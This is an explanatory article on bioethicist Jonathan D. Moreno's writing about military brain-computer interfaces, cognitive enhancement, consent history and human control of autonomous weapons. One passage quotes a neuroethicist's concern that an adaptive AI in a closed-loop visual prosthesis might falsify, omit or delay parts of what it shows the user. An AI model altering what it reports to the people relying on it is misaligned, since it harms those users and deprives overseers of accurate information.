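# Jonathan D. Moreno on brain-computer interfaces, cognitive enhancement and the soldier-machine link

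## Moreno's work on brain science and the military

Jonathan D. Moreno (born 1952) is an American bioethicist, historian of human experiments, and professor emeritus at the University of Pennsylvania. Since the early 2000s he has written about the military uses of brain science, including drugs that keep soldiers awake, brain scans that might detect lies, and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). BCIs record brain signals and turn them into commands for a device such as an artificial arm or, potentially, a weapon. Much of his work on these subjects concerns a soldier's judgement and freedom once he thinks partly through a machine.

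Moreno came to the subject as a historian. He was a senior staff member of three presidential advisory commissions and sat on several Pentagon advisory committees, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his book *Mind Wars*. One commission, which Bill Clinton created in 1994, investigated government-sponsored Cold War radiation experiments on unwitting people. Moreno drew on that work in *Undue Risk* (1999), his history of atomic, biological and chemical warfare experiments on human subjects. When he was ten, two dozen people came to the sanatorium run by his father, a psychiatrist, so that his father could observe the effects of LSD on them, according to *National Security, Neuroscience and Bioethics* (Burke 2006), an interview for the New York Academy of Sciences.

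### Secret experiments and the Nuremberg Code

Moreno's writing on state experiments brought him calls from strangers who were sure the government was tampering with their minds. *DARPA on Your Mind* (Moreno, 2004) begins with one such call. (DARPA is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the US military.) Moreno thinks the callers are mistaken but finds a "kernel of truth" in their fears, because American officials did spend years looking for ways to control minds.

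During the Korean War, US officials suspected North Korea and China of using hallucinogens to "brainwash" prisoners, and in the 1950s the CIA and the US Army began their own research on mind-altering drugs. Under the code name MKULTRA, the CIA gave LSD to people without telling them. One of them, the army anthrax expert Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel in 1953, and some have concluded that he was assassinated. That same year Harold Blauer, a tennis professional who had entered the New York State Psychiatric Institute with depression, died of a mescaline overdose. He had not agreed to any experiment, and the state had a secret contract with the Army Chemical Corps.

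By then, the judges who tried the Nazi doctors after the Second World War had written the Nuremberg Code, whose first line makes the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential". Less than two months after Blauer's death, the US secretary of defense issued a top-secret memorandum adopting the code as Pentagon policy for atomic, biological and chemical warfare experiments. Moreno writes that the government kept paying for psychological experiments without adequate consent through the rest of the decade. Some were covert, and others were not even classified. At a maternity hospital in Montreal, researchers tried to provoke emotional disturbance in women who had just given birth. In the 1960s the Army gave LSD to thousands of soldiers, many of whom seem to have known they would receive a hallucinogen but not where or how.

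The Pentagon thus had a strict written standard of consent while its own researchers ignored it, and soldiers could not invoke the standard as long as it was secret. That history explains why Moreno tends to begin with the same questions about any new technology, asking who will be able to see the experiments and who will be able to say no.

By 2004 the aim of the research had changed, and DARPA seemed to Moreno more interested in improving its own side's soldiers than in breaking down an enemy's personality. The ambition was old, as the Bavarian army had tried cocaine against fatigue on manoeuvres in 1883, but the new goals went much further: soldiers who could stay alert for up to seven days without harm, or who could act at a distance by thought alone. Better memory was another possibility. Neuroscientists had given mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, and the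 mice learned better. Moreno doubted that people would benefit in the same way, because the brain discards most of what it takes in, and someone who kept it all might find the result "maddening". He added that people's idea of who they are depends on what they remember, so changing their memory may change the person.

Moreno proposed that the government fund research on the ethics of this work, as it had done from the start in genetics. He also proposed that agencies such as DARPA set up advisory panels whose members held security clearances but were not federal employees. These panels would let outsiders review secret research, though the public would still have to rely on members who could not disclose what they had seen.

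### From *Mind Wars* to the horizon scan

The essay grew into a book, *Mind Wars* (Moreno, 2006), which surveyed the whole field, from brain imaging and anti-sleep drugs to speculative "neuroweapons" such as viruses that would carry mind-addling molecules into an enemy's brain. Talking to Burke that November, Moreno gave beta blockers as an example of the problems he had in mind. These heart drugs seem to weaken the link between an experience and the emotion it arouses. A soldier who took one before combat might escape lasting trauma, but "do we want an army of guilt-free soldiers?" When Burke suggested that most of DARPA's funding went to brain-related work, he replied that much of it did, but not most. A revised edition was published in 2012 as *Mind Wars: Brain Science and the Military in the 21st Century*.

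Tennison and Moreno (2012) briefly surveyed the field for scientists in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, a review article in *PLoS Biology*, and included funding figures. In the 2011 fiscal year, DARPA received about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience, the Army $55 million, the Navy $34 million and the Air Force $24 million. They also identified a conflict of purpose between scientists, who want rigorous proof that a technology works, and defence agencies, which want the most promising technology they can deploy. As a result, a device may reach soldiers before anyone has validated it.

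In a later Vice interview, *Jacked In Soldiers and Military Neuroethics*, Moreno went beyond the article to discuss machines that might fight without an operator and veterans who have to return a device they have grown used to. He said that most of the neuroscience DARPA supports is basic science and might never lead to military applications.

Since then Moreno has published on the subject mainly as a co-author, and his share in the results varies a good deal. He is one of eight authors on *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), a survey that presented officers at the British staff college in Shrivenham with nine ethical rules for enhancing soldiers that other scholars had drawn up in 2013. As far as the team knew, nobody had yet tried the rules out on the people who would have to follow them. The team held three workshops and then analysed answers from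 332 respondents, nearly all military officers.

Moreno is the first of six authors of a longer paper from the same year, *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022). ("Warfighter" is the US military's word for anyone in the armed services who takes part in combat.) Philosophers usually ask whether an army may use an enhancement that already exists. Moreno and his colleagues ask what could justify testing it on healthy soldiers, which has to happen before it can exist. They call this a "prequel".

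In Moreno's most recent joint work, *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) asked 33 participants from eight countries to name ethical problems that might arise where artificial intelligence meets human enhancement in the armed forces. After the organisers merged duplicates, 62 problems remained. The participants scored these anonymously and ended with 12, sorted by how soon each would matter. They placed prosthetic limbs under BCI control, and their effect on a person's sense of identity, within five years, coercion and consent at five to ten years, and the hacking of interfaces beyond ten. Moreno is one of 30 authors, so none of these placings is his own judgement. The article appeared in December 2025, but the panel met in Boston in June 2022. If the forecast periods run from that meeting, "within five years"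 means by the middle of 2027.

Moreno's latest book, *Absolutely Essential* (2025), is broader in scope and treats bioethics as both a product and a part of the international order that the Allies built after 1945. In *Putin, Xi, and Me*, an essay for the Hastings Center from around the time of the book's release, he calls consent the "key global norm" that separates bioethics from older medical ethics, and traces it to the trial of the Nazi doctors. He mentions brain weapons only in passing, as one of Vladimir Putin's interests. But if the order that supported the norm of consent is dissolving, as Moreno believes, a government that wants to test implants on its troops will face less outside pressure to get their consent first.

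### How reviewers received *Mind Wars*

One reviewer saw Moreno's closeness to government as a strength, and another saw it as a weakness. William Morgan, a US Air Force lieutenant who reviewed the 2012 edition for Strategic Studies Quarterly, put him on the "short list" of people qualified to write such a book and recommended it to almost anyone involved with the future of warfare. But he found it slow in places and longer than necessary, and thought it offered only broad solutions and left most of the hard questions to the reader.

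In *A Review of Mind Wars*, an edited version of which ran in the *National Catholic Reporter* in June 2007, Richard Thieme was much less comfortable with the book. Moreno assures his readers early on that he is "no loose cannon", and Thieme took this as a sign that an expert who wants officials to keep returning his calls has to say the right things in the right way. Many of the book's sources are anonymous, and many scientists "clammed up" when Moreno asked about their work, so readers cannot check what he reports. Thieme found the ethical discussion sane and reasonable but fit for a seminar room, because the details that would give it substance are secret.

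Moreno imagined meeting victims of MKULTRA in the 1950s, before any documents came to light. A respectable professor would have wrongly thought them deluded. The documents survived only because CIA staff overlooked some boxes of financial records when the agency's director ordered the MKULTRA files destroyed in 1973. Moreno used the example to question how anyone could be so sure that the people who call today are deluded.

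Thieme is right that a lack of public evidence does little to disprove the existence of a programme designed to leave none. But this doesn't make any particular caller's story true. He also suggests that the sect leader David Koresh may really have heard voices from a directed sound beam during the siege at Waco, but the only support for this is that such devices exist. His complaint about the limits of the book is harder to answer. Moreno had already acknowledged in 2004 that ethical debate needs transparency and that national security offers little of it. Tennison and Moreno were later encouraged that everything in their article was public, which suggested to them that an open discussion was possible. It is possible for the research that agencies disclose, but Thieme was worried about the research they don't.

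*Mind Wars* is still used as a work of reference. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) cite it in the introduction to *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, to support the statement that militaries have explored neurotechnology throughout this century, with some projects dating from the last. They later cite the *PLoS Biology* article for its list of military uses. Both times they draw on Moreno for facts about the field, not for an ethical argument. Nineteen years after *Mind Wars* first appeared, they judge that military use is still in its "very early stages", with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries.

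### Enhancement, dual use and autonomy

Cognitive enhancement means raising attention, memory, learning or other mental abilities above a healthy person's normal level. To separate it from medicine, Moreno and five colleagues borrow a distinction from *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics. Therapy treats people with a known disease, disability or impairment to restore them to normal health. Enhancement intervenes in the normal workings of body and mind "to augment or improve their native capacities and performances". Moreno and his colleagues adopt this distinction only as the most useful "rule-of-thumb".

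A pilot who takes an amphetamine on a long mission is using an enhancement under the Council's wording, because sleepiness is not a disease. Hereth and colleagues instead define enhancement as performance beyond what is statistically normal or typical of the species. By that definition, a pill that returns a tired pilot to ordinary alertness is not an enhancement, unless the pilot is compared with other people who have slept as little. Artificial limbs also blur the line between treatment and enhancement. Morgan, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, mentions reports of injured soldiers who still had partial use of a limb but asked surgeons to remove it because a prosthesis would get them back to full duty. The operation treats an injury, but the soldiers want it to improve their performance.

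The distinction still matters because it determines what can justify a risk. A paralysed patient may accept brain surgery in the hope of moving again. A healthy soldier has nothing to cure, so any case for operating on him must rest on another benefit, most likely to the mission.

Research is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. Moreno told Vice that neuroscience is "inherently dual use." His example was a remote sensor that shows how a lone special-forces soldier is coping with stress in the mountains and could also show a doctor how a Parkinson's patient is doing between visits. Tennison and Moreno add that the internet began as a military project and spread to civilians, but in neuroscience civilian research is ahead and the armed forces are trying to gather what they can from it. Dual use makes control difficult, because a ban on the military device could also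 take away the medical one.

Moreno and colleagues quote a strict definition of BCI, under which a true BCI uses only signals from the central nervous system and not from the nerves that serve the muscles. In a footnote, however, they extend the term in this paper to human-computer interfaces in general, and they count wearable augmented-reality systems among the non-invasive kind. A statement about "BCI" in the paper may therefore apply to a headset that reads no brain signals. In his 2004 essay, Moreno called the same technology a brain-machine interface.

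"Autonomy" has two meanings in this literature. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to decide for himself, and Tennison and Moreno worry about it in the case of a soldier who is not free to decline an enhancement. Machine autonomy is a machine's ability to act without human direction, as with the drones Moreno discussed with Vice. Increasing human control over a machine can reduce a soldier's personal autonomy. For example, an army might link a soldier's brain to a weapon to keep a human in charge of it, and order him to accept the link.

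## How brains and machines are linked, and what the link can do

Moreno and his co-authors describe four ways of linking a soldier's brain to a machine. The machine can decode brain signals and carry them out as commands. It can monitor the signals for tiredness, overload or alarm that the soldier has not reported. It can stimulate the brain to make him more alert or quicker to learn. Or it can combine several of these functions, so that the soldier and an AI system work on the same task and respond to each other.

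### Moving a machine with brain signals

Hans Berger, at the University of Jena, showed in the 1920s that electrodes on the scalp could record the brain's electrical activity, a technique now called electroencephalography (EEG). In 1965 Thelma Estrin of UCLA worked out that a computer would have to digitise such a recording, filter it, classify its patterns and translate them into an action such as moving a cursor, all at very high speed. Moreno and colleagues treat this as the first specification of a BCI, and interfaces still follow the same steps.

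The animal experiments that impressed Moreno used electrodes inside the brain. In his 2004 essay, he described a DARPA programme in which a monkey moved a robot arm in another room with neural impulses alone. DARPA had told Congress in 2002 that these impulses were the monkey's thoughts about moving its own arm, not merely the impulses that normally move it. The 2022 paper describes the link more cautiously, saying that electrodes pick up voltages that usually correspond to a mental state and that the machine acts on those voltages. At Duke University, monkeys learned to reach for and grasp objects through such a link. The Duke researchers reported in 2003 that the principle also held in people who were awake during brain surgery and so could cooperate.

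Moreno then described how this link could be used in war. Once a computer has digitised the impulses, it can send them over the internet as encrypted messages that steer an aircraft, inspect a target or release a weapon at any distance. Three years later, researchers taught a monkey to control a walking robot on the other side of the world with activity from its motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Tennison and Moreno considered this result together with work on artificial limbs that send touch signals back to the brain, and found it easy to imagine ground troops becoming obsolete. The robot experiment showed that distance is no obstacle to the signal, but walking is only a small part of what a soldier has to do.

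In people, the technique has gone furthest in medicine. In a trial called BrainGate, Matt Nagle, who had a spinal cord injury, learned to move a computer cursor using a brain implant. In the follow-up trial, Cathy Hutchinson, who had had a brainstem stroke, used a robotic arm to drink a bottle of coffee. Cables connected both of them to the computers that decoded their signals, and the BrainGate group did not announce successful experiments with a wireless version until 2021.

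Sternstein (2026) reports in *AI-powered military neurotech*, an article for Military Times, that patients who can neither move nor speak have used implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink to type words they only imagined. BrainGate's current implant turns imagined words into audible speech, using signals in the motor cortex that accompany an attempt to move the mouth. The US Defense Department is contributing $2.3 million to trials of the BrainGate implant in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a paralysing disease associated with military service.

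### Reading a soldier's state and reactions

A machine can also use brain signals that the soldier never meant as commands. DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme developed the idea of a "cognitive cockpit", which would record a pilot's brain activity and adjust the cockpit to suit. If the pilot had too much to look at, for example, the cockpit might give a warning as a sound. It would also rank information by urgency and remove distractions. By 2012 DARPA seemed to have dropped the programme's name and funding, though Tennison and Moreno thought later projects continued in its spirit.

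One of those was the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, which they described as portable binoculars that turn unconscious responses to danger into conscious information. The system depends on a brain wave called the P300, named for a positive change in voltage 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. The wave appears when a person sees something meaningful or out of place, sometimes before the person is aware of it. Researchers think it reflects the brain evaluating or sorting a stimulus, so it marks what the viewer finds significant, which may not be a threat.

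DARPA described the finished system in a press release, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012). A 120-megapixel camera covered a 120-degree field of view. Software picked out possible targets and showed them to an operator wearing an EEG cap at about ten images a second, and a computer recorded which images triggered the brain's response. DARPA tested the system in desert at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country at Camp Roberts in California.

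| Equipment in the DARPA tests | False alarms per hour | Targets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and software | 810 | not stated |
| Camera, software and operator in EEG cap | 5 | 91% |
| Full kit with a commercial radar added | not stated | 100% |

By DARPA's account, soldiers with binoculars, cameras and portable radars missed at least 47% of targets, so detecting 91% would be a large improvement. But the comparison in the table changes two things at once, by adding a human viewer and reading the viewer's brain. A viewer without a cap, pressing a key at each suspicious image, might also have rejected most of the birds and swaying branches that the software wrongly flagged, though probably not at ten images a second. Without a detection rate for the software alone, nobody can tell how many real targets the operator's brain missed. DARPA did not state in the release how many operators took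 part.

HRL Laboratories promised a head-worn device in *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011). A year later, the tested kit had its camera on a tripod and its software on laptops or larger computers, so it was not really a pair of binoculars. DARPA was handing the technology over to the Army's Night Vision Lab at the time.

Current military work on reading brain signals has the more modest aim of finding out whether someone is fit for the task. In 2009 a National Research Council report for the US Army rated in-helmet EEG a high priority and put it five to ten years away. The Air Force is still paying to develop something similar. Its $1.2 million contract with the company Neurable runs from June 2025 to February 2027, according to the official award record, SBIR's *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission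 optimization)* (2025). Neurable already sells $500 headphones with EEG sensors in the fabric. Its software learns which brain signals accompany slow or inaccurate work, and an app prompts the wearer to take a break when those signals appear.

For the Air Force, Neurable plans to track attention, stress, mental fatigue and signs of mild brain injury, using hearing protectors on duty and the headphones off duty. Adam Molnar, a co-founder, told Sternstein that the feedback is "informational and user-centered". According to the award record, however, both the soldier and the commander would get immediate feedback. The device could then help a tired pilot look after himself, but it would also let his superior see that he was tired.

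Neurable's staff have published some military results. *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection*, by Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues, reports that slow brain waves increased and fast ones decreased after exposure to blasts, with the change peaking after 10 to 15 minutes. Another company, Cogitat, has adapted a headband for pilot training and tested it with instructors at the Estonian Aviation Academy, according to *How can decoding brain waves help train pilots and surgeons?*, an article from NATO's technology accelerator, DIANA. Cogitat aims to tell whether a trainee is focused or distracted. Both companies are reporting on their own products. Even so, telling two broad states apart is much easier than decoding what a pilot intends to do.

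### Stimulating the brain

Machines can also stimulate the brain. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a magnetic field to produce small currents in the brain, and transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. Tennison and Moreno cited studies showing that magnetic stimulation improved working memory and learning in healthy people, and that direct current improved learning and memory. DARPA and the Army were also funding work on ultrasound devices small enough to fit in a helmet, which researchers hoped would stimulate the brain more deeply and precisely than magnets.

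Around 2012, Moreno told Vice that magnetic or electrical stimulation might appear in vehicles within ten years and in helmets within twenty. The ten years have passed, and in 2025 Mantellassi and Madziwa still listed stimulation to improve alertness, concentration or memory among the potential military uses of neurotechnology.

The closest example to a field test in Moreno's work involves the US Navy SEALs. In 2017 a Navy special operations commander called for a non-invasive stimulation device to improve performance. Halo Neuroscience already had the Halo Sport, a direct-current headset meant to improve physical performance. Moreno and colleagues write that SEALs reportedly tested it for cognitive enhancement at five sites and performed better, for instance when short of sleep.

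Moreno and his colleagues themselves call the headset's effect on cognition anecdotal, and they don't report the number of participants, the size of the effect or any comparison group. SEALs who know they are wearing a performance headset may try harder, and people tend to improve at a test when they repeat it. To rule out both explanations, researchers would have to give some of the men a headset that looked and felt the same but delivered no effective current. Without that comparison, the reports show that an elite unit was interested in the device but provide little evidence about whether it works.

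The Air Force Research Laboratory has a more ambitious project, the Individualized Neural Learning System. Jordan, in *AFRL neurotechnology partnership aims to accelerate learning*, describes the system the laboratory hopes to build, which would adjust a trainee's mental state while he learns a skill so that airmen could pick up new knowledge "on the fly".

### Sharing a task with AI

The Air Force design is a closed-loop system that measures brain activity, acts on it, measures the result and adjusts itself. In a simpler example from Tennison and Moreno, a sensor that shines near-infrared light into the head might detect that a soldier's brain is working poorly and trigger magnetic stimulation from a coil in his helmet. With AI, the loop can include the task as well as the soldier. DARPA's biology office has called its ultimate goal "BCI-AI fusion", in which a person and an AI system send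 signals to each other and share control of a task. Sharing control raises the question of who is responsible for the result.

DARPA's main attempt to build such a link for healthy soldiers was the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3. The agency announced it in 2018 and explained why it was needed in *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), when it chose six research teams. Al Emondi, the programme manager, expected drones, AI and cyber operations to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology, and thought a better interface would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". DARPA planned to use the interface for drone swarms and active cyber defence, and Emondi imagined soldiers putting on a headset for a mission and taking it off afterwards.

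The teams needed to get far more detailed signals than ordinary EEG provides, without surgery, and most also needed a way to send signals back.

| N3 team | Reading from the brain | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles in the brain turn neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles work in reverse |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Ultrasound guides light into and out of the brain | Interfering electric fields |
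| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Light detects minute changes in active tissue | None |
| Palo Alto Research Center | None | Ultrasound combined with magnetic fields |
| Rice University | Scattered light | Magnetic fields, after a genetic technique makes neurons sensitive to them |
| Teledyne | Miniature magnetic sensors | Focused ultrasound |

"Nonsurgical" systems can still be invasive. DARPA classed the Battelle and Rice systems as "minutely invasive" because they put something into the brain, though without an operation. A soldier could take off the headset after a mission, as Emondi imagined, but could not remove the particles or the altered neurons.

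DARPA planned N3 as a four-year programme with human trials in the last phase. By December 2020 Battelle had funding for the second of three phases. It was working with the Air Force Research Laboratory and several universities on injectable particles that a magnet would guide to the right part of the brain (Battelle, 2020). A researcher on the project said the first phase had demonstrated the "main physics" of converting magnetic energy into electrical energy and back, to activate neurons without contact. Human trials would follow only if DARPA chose the team for the third phase. This was progress on one component and still far from letting a commander direct a swarm. Neither DARPA's announcement nor Battelle's reports a test on a person.

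A closed loop between a brain and an AI system exists in medicine. Sternstein describes a prosthesis for people who have lost their sight, developed with $2 million from a Pentagon-backed consortium. The AI decodes brain signals that indicate what the person is trying to see and converts camera images into signals that the brain perceives as shapes and motion. It then compares the two and adjusts its output to add detail. So far it operates only in clinical trials. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the National Defense University, told Sternstein that nobody monitors the signals passing between the AI and the brain. As the AI adapts, it might falsify part of the scene, leave something out or deliver an image late. A blind patient at home could probably live with an occasional error of that kind, but a soldier might open fire because of one.

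### Implants and headsets compared

Nearly all the best results come from implants, because the skull and scalp weaken and blur the brain's signals. An electrode inside the cortex can record a single neuron, while EEG picks up the combined activity of large areas. Surgeons can also lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, which still requires opening the skull, or thread them through a blood vessel on a stent. DARPA once invited proposals for a much more capable implant that would record more than a million neurons and stimulate more than 100,000 in real time, Electronics360 reported. Discover's *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Meld Mind and Machine* described the agency's implant projects as "in their infancy" and far from human trials.

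Getting the better signal requires surgery. Moreno and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Naufel and Klein for a 20 to 40% risk of surgical complications and a 24 to 50% risk of hardware complications. They do not say which implants these ranges cover, how serious the complications were or how long after the operation they occurred. An infection cured by antibiotics might count the same as a bleed in the brain. If the lower figures apply to a military implant, an army that fitted 100 soldiers should expect about 20 to have surgical complications and about 24 to have hardware complications, although some might have both. These risks raise the question of whether healthy people may consent to such an implant.

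Headsets don't require surgery but have their own risks. Moreno and his co-authors list possible effects on personality and memory, as well as dependence on the device, and say researchers can only speculate about how common these would be. AI makes the risks harder to predict, because after six months the device may no longer behave as it did when the soldier agreed to try it. They also argue that a device worn on the skin may be functionally equivalent to an implant if it changes how the wearer thinks.

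For the near future the same paper, which opens with talk of bionic "super soldiers", favours headsets. It describes the case for implants in combat as "unsubstantiated" and perhaps marginal, and predicts more benefit from non-invasive devices that speed up training, language learning and intelligence analysis.

### Whether a direct link beats a joystick

Moreno himself raised the most practical doubt when Vice asked him about brain-powered drones. He said the interesting question was whether connecting a device directly to the brain had any practical advantage over pressing a button or pulling a joystick, and he left it open. The 2022 paper makes a similar objection to a RAND Corporation study in which specialists judged how useful various BCI capabilities would be to ground troops. RAND had not asked them to compare these capabilities with existing technology, so a BCI could score well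 even if a radio or a touchscreen did the same job.

Mantellassi and Madziwa call the control of uncrewed vehicles one of the most probable military uses of BCIs, but progress with drones has been slow. In 2016 Panagiotis Artemiadis of Arizona State University tested whether one operator could control three drones by EEG, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Drone Control*. In 2021 the British defence company Ultra Electronics showed a prototype at a security exhibition. DroneDJ (2021) wrote that the demonstration looked like someone staring hard at a computer screen for a long time before a drone took off, made a turn or two and landed.

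In September 2026 a Manchester start-up, NeuroDoctrine, again flew three drones. The operator kept his hands in his pockets and wore a headband that picked up signals from the visual cortex, at the back of the head. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026) reports that NeuroDoctrine needs about six hours to calibrate the headband to each new person. The company advertises 98% accuracy, a delay of under 300 milliseconds and control of more than 500 systems by one operator, but has published no test data for these figures.

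Even if the accuracy figure is right, a pilot who gave one command a second would see an error about every 50 seconds. Nobody could steer 500 aircraft individually, so software would have to do nearly all the flying while the operator chose among a few options, which he could do with a button. Tennison and Moreno's 2012 warning about unvalidated devices applies to a product like this.

Emondi's argument about speed has the same problem. A direct link saves the time it takes to move a hand. If a commander spends most of his time understanding the situation and deciding what to do, the link will save him little. A system that relies on the P300 also has to wait about a third of a second for the brain's response alone. The advantage is clearest where hands are no use, as for a paralysed patient or an operator viewing ten images a second, and it is much harder to make the case for a healthy pilot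 with a free hand.

Companies that build controls for people with working hands have so far used technologies other than BCIs. In 2025 Meta launched augmented-reality glasses with a wristband, the Neural Band, that responds to electrical signals from the muscles and so is not strictly a BCI. BAE Systems has unveiled a new helmet display for fighter pilots who will have to command drones from the cockpit (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*).

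## Who controls the weapon, and who is responsible

A soldier who steers a machine with his brain can fight from another continent. Tennison and Moreno see this as part of a long trend in which firearms, aircraft, aerial bombs and remotely operated drones each took fighters further from the people they killed and weakened the "visceral reality of combat". They don't say whether the distance makes killing easier.

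Defenders of remote and AI-guided weapons expect fewer civilian deaths. An operator out of danger can wait and look again before firing, and a guided weapon can hit one room instead of a whole street. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that AI could enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Moreno does not make this argument in the 2012 article or in his interview with Vice. Precision helps only if the operator has picked the right person, and an operator watching through a camera may know less about that person than someone nearby would.

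Moreno thought that killing from a distance could still harm the person who does it. He told Vice that dropping the bomb on Hiroshima changed the lives of the crew, and that the same could happen to drone pilots. Hereth and colleagues write that if AI let one operator control a large number of drones, the moral burden of killing would fall on very few people.

### Machines that fight alone

Moreno saw "real ethical advantages" in a fighter with no human operator at all. It could have the rules of engagement in its program. It would not rape or pillage, or take revenge for a dead friend, and it would not do what Robert Bales did. (Bales, a US Army staff sergeant, murdered 16 Afghan villagers in 2012.)

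Even so, Moreno was not sure that removing people was a good idea. He had heard officers say that an army needs many different personalities, because nobody knows which will matter once an operation goes wrong. He said the robot army in *Star Wars* always loses because its members are all the same. He expected armies to want both human and autonomous fighters.

This argument is awkward because the variety he values includes men like Bales. It works better as a point about shared faults. If ten thousand machines run the same software and it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, they may all make that mistake on the same day, whereas ten thousand soldiers would not.

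Moreno thought such fighters were "way, way out in the future", and a creative robot soldier may still be, but simpler autonomous weapons already exist. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites Bullfrog, a system that automatically aims guns at drones, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon set those deadlines two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

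Moreno also told Vice that the brain understands context and computers can't, which is out of date as a general statement. AI models in 2026 follow long documents, work out what an ambiguous instruction probably means and explain what is odd about a photograph. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Moreno and colleagues made the narrower claim that nobody had yet modelled the tacit judgement adults constantly use in social and emotional situations. Their examples of working AI were programs that play chess and Go. This narrower claim is also out of date, at least for conversation.

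It is less clear whether a model can interpret events on a battlefield, where information is limited and the enemy is trying to deceive it. A man running at a checkpoint may be an attacker, or he may be seeking help for a bleeding child in the car behind him. An army can't infer from a model's skill with text and pictures how often it would judge such cases correctly. Soldiers also misjudge them, so a fair test would compare the model's error rate with theirs.

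### What the Pentagon's directive requires

In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said the Pentagon's new strategy was about "human-machine collaborative combat networks", not AI and autonomy. Moreno and his co-authors found this reassuring, but pointed out that collaboration does not imply absolute human control at all times. For example, a pilot collaborates with an autopilot that does the flying for most of the flight.

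The rule they quote comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that the directive was last updated in January 2023. Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is the one to go by for now.

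Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some more concrete duties follow:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
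- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and turn its functions on and off.
- Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

These duties make supervision possible, but they don't set how much is required. An operator need not approve every shot or look at a target for any minimum time. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the key phrase, which had long been central to the American position in United Nations talks, had not changed. Forty-two other states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. "Meaningful" needs defining as much as "appropriate" does, although it sounds stricter.

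How closely Pentagon officials examine a weapon depends on how they classify it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Apart from some defensive and non-lethal systems, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they reach the troops, a review that semi-autonomous weapons don't require.

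### A target flagged by the brain

Suppose a soldier is watching a village through a long-range camera. He wears an EEG headset, and software shows him ten images a second. In one of them, a man repairing a water pipe on a roof lifts a metal tube. The soldier's brain responds before he is aware of noticing anything, and the headset flags the image. An AI system compares it with other pictures and recent reports, labels the tube a rocket launcher and puts the man at the top of a list of targets. The soldier looks at the enlarged picture for four seconds and presses "approve", and a missile kills the man.

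| | What he knew | What he did not know | How he could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | The picture looked suspicious and the AI ranked it first | Why his brain had responded, and how far the AI relied on that response | Refuse, or ask for another view |
| Commander | How little time he allowed for each decision, and the test results if anyone had passed them on | What was in this picture | Allow more time, or require a second source |
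| Designer | How often the headset raised false alarms and how the AI weighed them | Where and how the army would use the system | Set a stricter threshold, or hide the ranking until the soldier had judged the picture for himself |

In DARPA's tests, its brain-reading target finder detected 91% of targets and produced five false alarms an hour. At those rates, if one real target appeared every two hours, only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. A soldier who knew this would examine each picture with suspicion, but one who had heard only the 91% figure might not.

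The flag, the ranking and the approval may also amount to a single check, though they look like three. If the AI uses the brain's response as evidence, and the soldier sees the ranking before he studies the picture, all three may rest on the same first glance.

Lukasz Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* (2026), expects people to defer to such a system. He cites a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. He worries more about closed-loop interfaces, which adjust the brain while they read it. Such a device might calm a soldier or narrow his attention without his noticing, and he would mistake the result for his own judgement. Kamienski compares this to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a sentence before the writer notices. Shaw and Nave's study did not test this, because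 its participants took advice from an outside system and could have known that the advice was not their own thought.

Kamienski also contrasts human judgement with AI, saying that people build a hypothesis from fragments while AI selects whatever past data make likely. This contrast is too simple for 2026, when AI models form and test hypotheses as they look for faults in software. His worry about deference does not depend on this contrast, since people can defer to a very capable system as well as to a poor one.

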